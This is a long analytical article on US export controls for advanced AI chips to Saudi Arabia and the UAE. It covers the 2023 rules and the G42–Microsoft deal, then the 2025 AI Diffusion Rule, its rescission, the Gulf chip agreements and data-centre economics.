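BIS had begun to restrict sales to the Middle East before it published the revision. In a filing of 28 August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that during the quarter ending in July the government had told the company it needed additional licences to sell A100s and H100s to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. Nvidia did not name the countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *NVIDIA*. BIS had done the same with China a year earlier, first notifying the leading seller privately and then publishing a rule for everyone.

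The October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to close routes through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties" to China. It feared that Chinese buyers would use chips obtained this way to train models for autonomous weapons, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks.

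BIS reused country lists that it already kept for other reasons, such as D:4, which covers missile proliferation. These lists matched the risk of diversion poorly. In 2024, a Saudi university needed a licence to buy H100s, but a Malaysian server trader with no Chinese parent did not, even though Malaysia was apparently a smuggling route to China.

The rule was much easier on the Gulf than on China for weaker chips. A new licence exception let sellers ship paragraph "b" chips to either, provided the buyer was not military and had placed a written order. Sellers to China, but not to Saudi Arabia or the UAE, had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days to see whether it objected.

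The rule's text presumed approval for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but commentators described it as close to a ban on leading chips for the Gulf. *Navigating the US-China AI Race in the Gulf*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, said the rule appeared to deny both countries licences for Nvidia and AMD chips. An opinion piece published by PubAffairs Bruxelles said it had effectively barred Nvidia's best chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that officials had slowed large licences for the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. Gulf buyers therefore had good reason not to rely on the published policy when judging their chances of approval.

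### The headquarters test

A country list does not stop a Chinese company from buying chips for a data centre in an unlisted country. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips and had gained access to data centres abroad that held them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the headquarters test. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to send an advanced chip to any country if it knows that the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a server in Frankfurt to a Chinese cloud company's German subsidiary, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from D:5 countries from setting up cloud services elsewhere to keep training their models. The test was still in force in December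 2026.

The test applied to the company receiving the chip, not to customers who only rented time on it. A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 in Frankfurt could still rent one there from a German operator. BIS knew about this gap in October 2023 and asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules, including a duty to check who their customers were.

### G42 and the choice between China and America

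Group 42 Holding, known as G42, is an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. In 2023 G42 wanted American chips and partners, but it had extensive ties with China.

*Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* (Dent and Rumley 2024), a study for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, describes G42's ties to Chinese companies. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had signed an agreement with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in an earlier job. During the Covid-19 pandemic he signed another, for G42, with BGI Genomics, a Chinese company that the US Defense Department later blacklisted over military links. G42 denied that Chinese companies could reach its proprietary information. The White House was unconvinced and made the matter a priority in its dealings with the UAE throughout 2023.

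In December 2023 Xiao said at a conference that G42 "cannot work with both sides" and had to choose. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of a House of Representatives committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. Listing would have cut the company off from American technology, and it would also have been a serious diplomatic insult because of who chaired G42. In February G42's investment arm announced that it had sold all its investments in China.

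Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud and to curb its links with Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft said a binding agreement backed the commitments on security and responsible use, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Both governments apparently approved of the deal. A month later the two companies announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya, including a data centre.

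G42's break with China was less complete than it had first seemed. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Emirati investment firm, would take over G42's Chinese investments. Lunate also answered to Sheikh Tahnoun, G42's chairman, so he would keep control of them. Two House committees asked the White House for an intelligence review of G42's ties. When members of the China committee visited the region, the Emirati ambassador to Washington had their meetings in the UAE cancelled. Politico then reported that Microsoft planned to share less sensitive technology with G42 than it had intended.

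G42 made much more substantial changes inside its data centres. Dent and Rumley cite a September 2024 report by the news site Semafor that G42 had built new centres with Western hardware, removed parts with Chinese links from older ones, installed military-grade encryption and barred Chinese nationals from entering. It also hired American government contractors to inspect the defences. It began to receive H100s only after taking these steps. Also in September 2024, the UAE's president visited Washington, where the two governments issued a joint statement on cooperation in AI and other new technologies.

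For the United States, the bargain produced changes that an inspector could check at the sites where the chips would be, but it did much less to separate the Emirati leadership from China. Whether it succeeded depends on what officials most feared. Inspections and access bans reduce the risk that someone removes or misuses the chips, but they have little effect on capital or expertise that moves through another company with the same chairman.

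### The validated end user scheme for data centres

G42 had negotiated its terms case by case. On 2 October 2024 BIS introduced a standard procedure, data centre validated end user authorisation, for operators in any country that needed a licence for the most powerful chips, except D:5 countries. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) explains how this added to the validated end user programme BIS already ran for companies in China and India.

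An applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade this
- details of any dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export control lists
- its physical security, cybersecurity and staff access rules for every site that would hold the chips
- an account of how much computing power each intended use required
- a plan for keeping prohibited suppliers and technology out of the data centre

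The applicant also had to accept inspections by American officials. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would consider whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. An operator in Riyadh therefore could not meet that condition without the Saudi government.

An approved operator could receive chips, and most other controlled equipment its data centre needed, without a separate licence for each shipment. The approval covered only named sites. The operator could move chips between its approved sites but needed further permission to send them abroad, and BIS could suspend or revoke the approval at any time.

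Every six months the operator had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them, and who its customers were and what they used. An ordinary licence application deals mainly with a sale before it happens, but these reports would let BIS monitor a data centre for as long as it relied on the scheme. Some customers of a Gulf compute hub, such as ministries and state oil companies, might not want their use reported to a foreign government.

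The scheme also gave BIS a way to restrict rented compute before it had a general rule on the subject. According to the Federal Register, one condition BIS could impose was a promise not to provide computing power above a set threshold to organisations or countries of concern. An operator that accepted this condition could not rent large clusters to Chinese developers. BIS expected the scheme to bring only ten applications.

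### The choices at the end of 2024

By late 2024 both parties in Washington agreed that the United States should stay ahead of China in advanced technology, and the Biden administration had come to treat Gulf access to chips as part of that contest. The dispute was over how much access to give in return for safeguards. Dent and Rumley set out four options:

1. Remove the controls and let companies sell freely.
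2. Require licences but normally approve them, in return for promises about security.
3. Require licences and normally refuse them unless the buyer meets specific standards and accepts continuing checks, perhaps with a limit on the number of chips.
4. Ban advanced chip exports to the Gulf.

The written policy of October 2023 was the second option, but G42's experience was closer to the third, which Dent and Rumley preferred. They judged that free sales would put American technology at too much risk. They thought a ban would protect it best but would damage relations with several partners and almost certainly push them towards Chinese suppliers.

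They also wanted Washington to ask for more than secure data centres. Buyers need new chips every few years, which would give the United States repeated chances to press its demands. It could require a country to screen Chinese investment in sensitive industries, for example, or to limit its sovereign wealth funds' links with China. Such conditions might have covered Lunate as well as G42.

Gulf governments might see such demands as an attack on their sovereignty and buy from Huawei instead. Dent and Rumley took this risk seriously, although they described Huawei's chips as less powerful, less reliable and more expensive to run. Washington's leverage depended on that gap in quality. In 2024 the gap was wide enough for G42 to strip Chinese-linked equipment from its data centres to get Nvidia's chips, but the same demand would be riskier if the gap narrowed.

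Saudi Arabia had no agreement comparable to G42's and was reportedly still discussing what security standards it would have to meet. Officials were reportedly also considering a cap on how many chips selected buyers could receive. BIS turned this idea into limits for whole countries in January 2025.

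## The January 2025 plan to ration chips by country

The country limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in January 2025 had a precedent. In 1996 the US Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers and, for most tiers, capped the power of the computers they could import without a licence. Over the next six years, the government raised the cap for civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and most of the Middle East five times, because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

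### The supercomputer tiers of the 1990s

The department measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, explains that officials assigned each country to a tier based on its record on weapons proliferation, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would pass computers on.

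| Tier | Main members in 1996 | When a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, most of Southeast Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No sales allowed |

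By 2002 the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 countries was 190,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), 27 times the 1996 limit. A new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would by then have restricted sales of many office computers.

Officials based the new limits of July 1999 on the servers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors that they expected to reach the market a year later. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), Senate testimony from the General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog, describes how they made this choice. The government argued that such machines were too "widely available" to control, but Johnson found that it had never defined the term or worked out which military uses it most needed to prevent. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a new American combat aircraft, on computers of 4,000 to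 6,000 MTOPS. By February 2000 the Russian and Chinese armed forces could buy machines that fast without a licence.

A buyer could also link several computers that were each below the limit, using software available on the internet.

The tiers shifted much of the work of checking buyers from the government to the sellers. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. In late 1996 and early 1997, IBM's Russian subsidiary sold computers to Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The United States had already refused to license several computer sales to Russia for nuclear work. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers*, a Russian official said the atomic energy ministry had bought one IBM machine through a series of European middlemen,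 and reporters later found that the laboratory had 16.

The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998. It paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million and admitted that it had reason to believe the laboratory would use the computers in work on nuclear explosives, according to the Justice Department statement in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). The US government wanted the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia agreed only to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

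The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited the total computing power that a buyer, company or country could acquire. This avoided one weakness of the tiers, because linking many small purchases together would not get around the limit.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule required a licence to send the most powerful chips, those in paragraph "a" of 3A090, to any country, but it exempted some buyers and set limits for others.

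The plan left eighteen partners almost exempt: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). A company in one of these places could buy any number of chips without a licence if its ultimate parent was also based in one of them or in the United States. It had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent those companies enough compute to train the most advanced models.

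For Macau and the embargoed countries of Group D:5, such as China, BIS left its strict policy unchanged.

All other countries fell into a middle group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts their number at about 120. The group included Saudi Arabia, the UAE, India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland. Before the rule, a seller could send an H100 to Warsaw or Singapore without a licence unless the buyer or its intended use raised a problem. Sales to Riyadh and Abu Dhabi had needed licences since 2023, so the main change for them was a published limit.

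BIS also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI model responds. The rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from the favoured group. Anyone could still use such a model over the internet.

### The limits in H100s

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of chip power, added up over all the chips a buyer received. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the small-order limit of 26.9 million works out as:

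26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The table converts the other limits in the same way.

| Route for a middle-group country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion for the whole country | 100,000 |
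| Approved national company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion per company in each country | 100,000 |
| Approved national company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion per company in each country | 270,000 |
| Approved national company, 2027 | 5.06 billion per company in each country | 320,000 |
| Approved company from the US or a partner | 7 percent of its own total compute in any one country | Depends on the company |

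The caps limited computing power, so newer chips would have used them up faster. Nvidia's B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could have bought only about 22,000 under the basic cap.

### What Saudi Arabia could have bought

A Saudi university that wanted a few hundred H100s would first have tried the small-order exception, which required no licence, only a signed statement that the university had not used up its yearly limit. Purchases under the exception did not count towards the national cap, which covered only licensed sales. But the limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund controls many of the kingdom's largest companies, so BIS might have treated several of them as one buyer.

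Saudi buyers also may not have been able to use the exception at all. The section that created it excluded only D:5 countries, Macau and companies based there. But another section of the regulations listed the only exceptions that sellers could use for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the small-order exception was not on the list. Saudi Arabia was in D:4, so on a strict reading its buyers could not use an exception that was open to Poland and Brazil. The omission may have been a drafting mistake.

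For larger purchases, a Saudi company without special status would have needed an ordinary licence. BIS would normally have approved applications until the country's licensed total reached about 50,000 H100s, then refused them. Saudi buyers would have competed for this quota, and each application would have had to include a firm purchase order. BIS could have raised the cap to as much as 100,000 if the Saudi government had given Washington satisfactory promises about protecting the chips.

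A Saudi company could get far more by becoming a "national validated end user" under a new version of the data-centre scheme that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had introduced in October 2024. Each approved company's limit would start at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and reach 320,000 in 2027. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that these chips did not count towards the national cap. There was also no limit on the number of approved companies, so two Saudi companies could have held 640,000 H100s between them by 2027, nearly 13 times the basic cap for the whole country.

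The conditions were demanding. The Saudi and American governments first had to reach an arrangement. Besides reporting to BIS every six months, as under the 2024 scheme, the company had to:

- stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies
- keep its server rooms windowless, and have either guards on constant patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
- exclude anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country from unescorted access
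- show that it could prove the chips were still in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers

Saudi Arabia could also host chips owned by an American cloud company. With a single approval as a "universal validated end user", the company could build data centres almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau. It had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States and at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 partners combined. No more than 7 percent could be in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in Saudi Arabia.

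This route offered the most compute. Estimates by Epoch AI and Stanford HAI imply that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned roughly 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Seven percent of that is about 850,000. The five companies would probably not have put their whole allowance in one country, but the figure shows how strongly the rule favoured hosting American companies over buying chips independently.

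BIS meant to keep the most advanced training out of the middle group of countries, whoever owned the chips. An approved company needed further US permission to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in Saudi Arabia, but it could run finished models there or make small adjustments to them. Saudi Arabia could still have become a large compute hub for everyday AI services.

### The case for the rule

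The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that the next generation of AI models would make it much easier to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and monitor populations. Training such a model required thousands of advanced chips linked together, so BIS could control who trained one by controlling where large clusters went. Small purchases posed much less risk, and the rule let most of them through.

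The earlier country lists of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had left gaps that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could use. With a worldwide licence requirement, the government could see where large numbers of chips were going and who would use them. BIS also saw a risk of theft or diversion in every foreign sale, even to an ally.

BIS did not want to stop the spread of AI altogether. It wrote that people outside the United States would find valuable uses for the technology that American companies would miss, and that American developers might need large data centres abroad. It set the limits for approved national companies to keep each company's cluster about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed for the most advanced models. The much lower national cap gave companies a reason to accept the security conditions. BIS published the limits for three years ahead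 so that companies and governments could plan.

This case was strongest in linking the number of chips a company could buy to its security. Under the 2023 rule, Gulf buyers had not known how many chips they could get or what they had to do to get more, and G42 had spent months negotiating its own terms. The 2025 rule gave every company in the middle group a written list of conditions and a specific number of chips. The 12-month lag was harder to defend because it relied on a forecast of cluster growth up to 2027, and the supercomputer limits of the 1990s had needed their first increase after about three years.

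### The objections

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day of its release. Its vice-president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, complained that the administration had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, and that they covered technology already found in gaming computers. The second complaint was weak, because BIS had widened an existing exception for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Sellers could send these chips without a licence to any country outside D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer's parent company was based in Macau or a D:5 country.

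Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president of Oracle, which was building cloud data centres around the world, wrote that the plan would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to China. That figure cannot describe the market at the time, because Epoch AI estimates that the 18 partners and the whole middle group together have received only about 18 percent of AI compute since 2022. Glueck's warning makes more sense as a forecast that countries under a cap would turn to Huawei and stay with it. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that China could not fill the gap in the near term because it was short of AI chips itself. That was a good answer for 2025, but the rule's limits ran to 2027, and Chinese production could grow by then.

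Microsoft stood to gain from the favourable terms for American cloud companies, but it also wanted changes. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would worry about getting enough American computing power in future. He supported security standards for data centres but opposed the limits on quantity. A company choosing where to put its AI systems for the next decade would probably care more about the risk of a future shortage than about whether the cap had already been reached.

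The European Union objected to being divided. Ten of its 27 members were among the 18 partners, 16 were in the middle group, and Cyprus was in D:5, according to the list compiled by the Trade Compliance Resource Hub. Goods normally move freely within the EU, but a German company would have needed American permission to send H100s to a customer in Poland. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

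In 1999, the year Poland joined NATO, the United States moved it, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Brazil into the top tier for supercomputer exports, the Arms Control Association reported. The 2025 plan put Poland back in the middle tier. Polish ministers objected to this treatment of an ally and raised it with the European Commission. BIS had said it chose the 18 partners for their measures against diversion and because they had companies that would use advanced AI to serve shared security interests. But it did not publish an assessment of each country, so Poland could not tell which criteria it had not met or what it would have to change.

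India had the same national cap as Switzerland, which meant one H100 for every 28,000 Indians compared with one for every 180 Swiss. India's electronics and semiconductor association expected little effect on small projects but warned that companies might have to delay or shrink data centres that needed several hundred thousand chips. Indian companies could seek approved status, which would have let them buy well beyond the cap, but this depended on an agreement between the two governments and on each company's willingness to open its records to American officials.

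Switzerland, which had been in the top tier in 1996, wanted to join the favoured group. The cap threatened its research more than its industry. Its national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which did not count towards the cap because they had arrived before 2025. Buying the same number again would have used more than a fifth of the country's quota.

Some critics thought the rule was too loose. The AI company Anthropic supported it but asked the government to lower the small-order limit, because smugglers could set up a series of companies that each bought just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million. Tracing parent companies would not stop this if no records linked the owners to each other.

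### The announcement of 13 May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Donald Trump was in Riyadh that day, at the start of a week of chip agreements with Gulf governments. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

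The government did not formally repeal the rule for the next 18 months. The rule had legally taken effect on 13 January, so its text remained in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) while officials ignored much of it. The regulations still required a company selling H100s to Poland to have a licence, but the government had promised not to punish it for lacking one. Such a promise does not clearly bind a later administration, and the government generally has five years to seek penalties for an export violation.

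Sales to Saudi Arabia had needed a licence since 2023 because the kingdom was in Country Group D:4. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced that requirement with a worldwide one. If BIS was ignoring the worldwide requirement, it was unclear which provision still applied to Saudi Arabia. In practice, sellers kept applying for licences for the Gulf, and BIS kept deciding on them as if the older requirement were still in place.

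The same drafting affected the headquarters test for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The 2025 rule had removed the most powerful chips from one of the provisions behind the test because a worldwide requirement would cover those sales anyway. Someone selling these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia might therefore have argued that the promise not to enforce the rule protected the sale.

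BIS rejected that argument in guidance that law firms reported in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the headquarters test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the government's promise had never covered it. The guidance settled the question of Chinese subsidiaries 13 months after the original announcement. Sellers to other countries had to rely on the promise until November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of the rule.

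## The Gulf agreements of 2025 and the argument over them

President Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, as his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The administration replaced the rule's published limits with separate negotiations with each Gulf government, over much larger numbers of chips. Most of what it announced was only a plan. Sales still needed licences, and the Commerce Department did not approve large sales to the Saudi and Emirati state-backed AI companies until November.

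### Saudi Arabia and Humain

On 12 May Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It builds data centres, rents out compute and develops Arabic-language models. The next day Humain and Nvidia agreed to build up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, using several hundred thousand chips. The first phase was a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest chip, according to NVIDIA (2025). Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Nvidia's huge deal with AI startup Humain* that Nvidia's rival AMD signed a $10 billion deal with Humain for another 500 megawatts.

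Saudi Arabia also promised to invest $600 billion in the United States. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) includes $20 billion, about 3 percent of the total, from the Saudi company DataVolt for American AI data centres and energy infrastructure. The fact sheet did not tie the kingdom's spending on American data centres to the number of chips it would receive.

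### The UAE and the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's agreement did make that connection. On 15 May the two governments announced a framework called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. These commitments added to its March pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

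The main project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that will cover 10 square miles and eventually draw 5 gigawatts of nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, the Emirati company that had cut its Chinese ties to get Nvidia chips, is building it. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserves the compute for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, and promises stricter checks on who their customers are.

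A week later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it would use the first gigawatt with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States.

The public announcements did not give the number of chips the UAE could buy. Freifeld's *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* reported a preliminary agreement on 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 20 percent, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. According to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), G42's share could reach the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s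 over the life of the deal. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an approved Emirati company could have held about 320,000 by 2027.

Freifeld's sources described a draft, and BIS still had to license the sales. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* was therefore wrong to call the 500,000 chips a "guaranteed import quota".

### Why companies build in the Gulf

American cloud companies were short of electricity at home. Data centres used about 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited by MENA TECH. The Carnegie Endowment found that a new power source took five years on average to connect to the American grid in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive. Lawmakers in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed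 bills to block new data centres.

In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. The Carnegie study estimated that a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE before the 2026 war with Iran, compared with 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE's lead over the United States is small, and the best American sites are much faster than the Emirati average. OpenAI, for example, switched on the first part of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months.

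American projects keep up partly by generating their own power from gas turbines, which are becoming hard to buy. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. If such shortages delayed American projects by a year, the United States would fall from second to fifth in Carnegie's ranking of ten countries. A company that builds in Abu Dhabi as well as Texas partly protects itself against such delays.

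Gulf governments can also pay for data centres before anyone has agreed to use them. Private developers usually have to sign up tenants before banks will lend, but Marmore, a research firm, reports that sovereign wealth funds allow Gulf projects to skip this step. It counted more than 174 active and planned projects worth over $93 billion, while the region's market for renting data-centre space was worth only about $4 billion in 2025, so some of these buildings may stand empty if foreign customers don't come. Gulf funds also invest abroad. EnterpriseAM lists a $30 billion AI infrastructure consortium of the Emirati fund MGX, Microsoft and the American asset manager BlackRock.

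Land is plentiful, since open desert surrounds the main cities. The region also lies between large markets. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, a distance light would cover in about 16 milliseconds through a straight optical fibre. Such short delays matter for live translation or industrial robots, but the Carnegie study found that they made little difference to most uses of AI so far. Cushman & Wakefield Core, a property consultancy, ranks Abu Dhabi among the world's top three markets for fibre connections. However, DIGITIMES (2026) warned that cutting a few seabed cables could isolate the data centres from their customers.

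Gulf officials and consultants most often cite cheap electricity as the reason for building data centres there, but the evidence on it conflicts. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* puts industrial prices in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi at 5 to 7 US cents per kilowatt-hour. But GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States, and found that energy was cheaper in the United States and total costs were similar. The UAE has some of the world's cheapest solar power, but its regulations do not let data centres contract to buy power from a solar farm, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

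### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

The disagreement over prices matters less than it seems to, because electricity is a small part of the cost. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses:

1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours

A Gulf operator would pay about $530 million a year for electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the middle of the Oxford Economics range. An American operator would pay about $700 million at an assumed 8 cents, roughly the recent average for industrial customers in the United States.

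The chips cost far more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports figures from the brokerage Bernstein that imply a gigawatt site costs between $30 billion and $44 billion to build and equip. The example below uses $35 billion. The Carnegie study cites a Bank of America estimate that chips, servers and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of such spending, or $28 billion in this example. The study assumes that operators replace chips every four years, so the equipment costs $7 billion a year. The other $7 billion of the $35 billion total pays for buildings, cooling and electrical systems, which the example spreads over 20 years.

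| Yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site | Gulf | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $7.00 billion | $7.00 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical systems | $0.35 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Electricity | $0.53 billion | $0.70 billion |
| Total | $7.88 billion | $8.05 billion |

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the total cost in the Gulf and 9 percent in the United States. In the United States, the computing equipment costs ten times as much as the electricity, and in the Gulf it costs 13 times as much. If the chips last six years instead of four, the American ratio falls to about seven, which matches an estimate by New Street Research, an investment research firm. The example leaves out interest, tax, staff and differences in building costs.

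The Gulf operator saves about $175 million a year on electricity, or 2 percent of the total. If GovAI is right that American energy is cheaper, the American operator has the saving instead, but it is probably still small. Speed is worth much more. The Carnegie study estimates that a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $178 million over its life. Ten such sites would lose nearly $1.8 billion, about what the Gulf operator would save on electricity in ten years.

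In the Carnegie model, the UAE came out only 3.5 percent ahead of the United States, even with its faster construction. A 5 percent change in revenue would matter more than twice as much. Companies therefore probably choose Abu Dhabi more for Emirati money and customers, and to avoid American delays, than for low running costs.

The region could not take over much of the world's AI computing in any case. At full power, the 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, more than 5 percent of the electricity the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

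### The approvals of 19 November 2025

Licensing was slow after the May tour. The Commerce Department pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment promises before the department would approve sales, and the State Department remained uneasy about sending sensitive technology there, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's relations with China.

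The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The decision came in November during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, when he raised the Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that the approval covers an amount of computing power. The companies could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips.

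Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. BIS was still discussing them with the companies and said it would monitor compliance. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman, who supports the sales, asked the government to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries.

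To compare the approvals with the old limits, one has to decide what counts as one GB300. Nvidia uses the name for a module that joins two AI processors to a general-purpose one, but chip counts often refer to single AI processors. Counted by the EAR's method, each of these performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000

If "GB300" means one AI processor, each company's approval comes to 35,000 × 60,000, or 2.1 billion. If it means the whole module, the figure doubles to 4.2 billion. The table uses the smaller figure. Reports of the May draft support that choice, because 100,000 single processors a year for three years would equal about 1.1 million H100s, which is within the range reported for G42.

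| Limit, approval or proposal | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: basic cap for a whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 0.79 billion | 50,000 |
| November 2025 approval: one company | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: approved national company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| May 2025 draft: G42's share for one year | 6 billion | 380,000 |
| May 2025 draft: the whole UAE for one year | 30 billion | 1.9 million |

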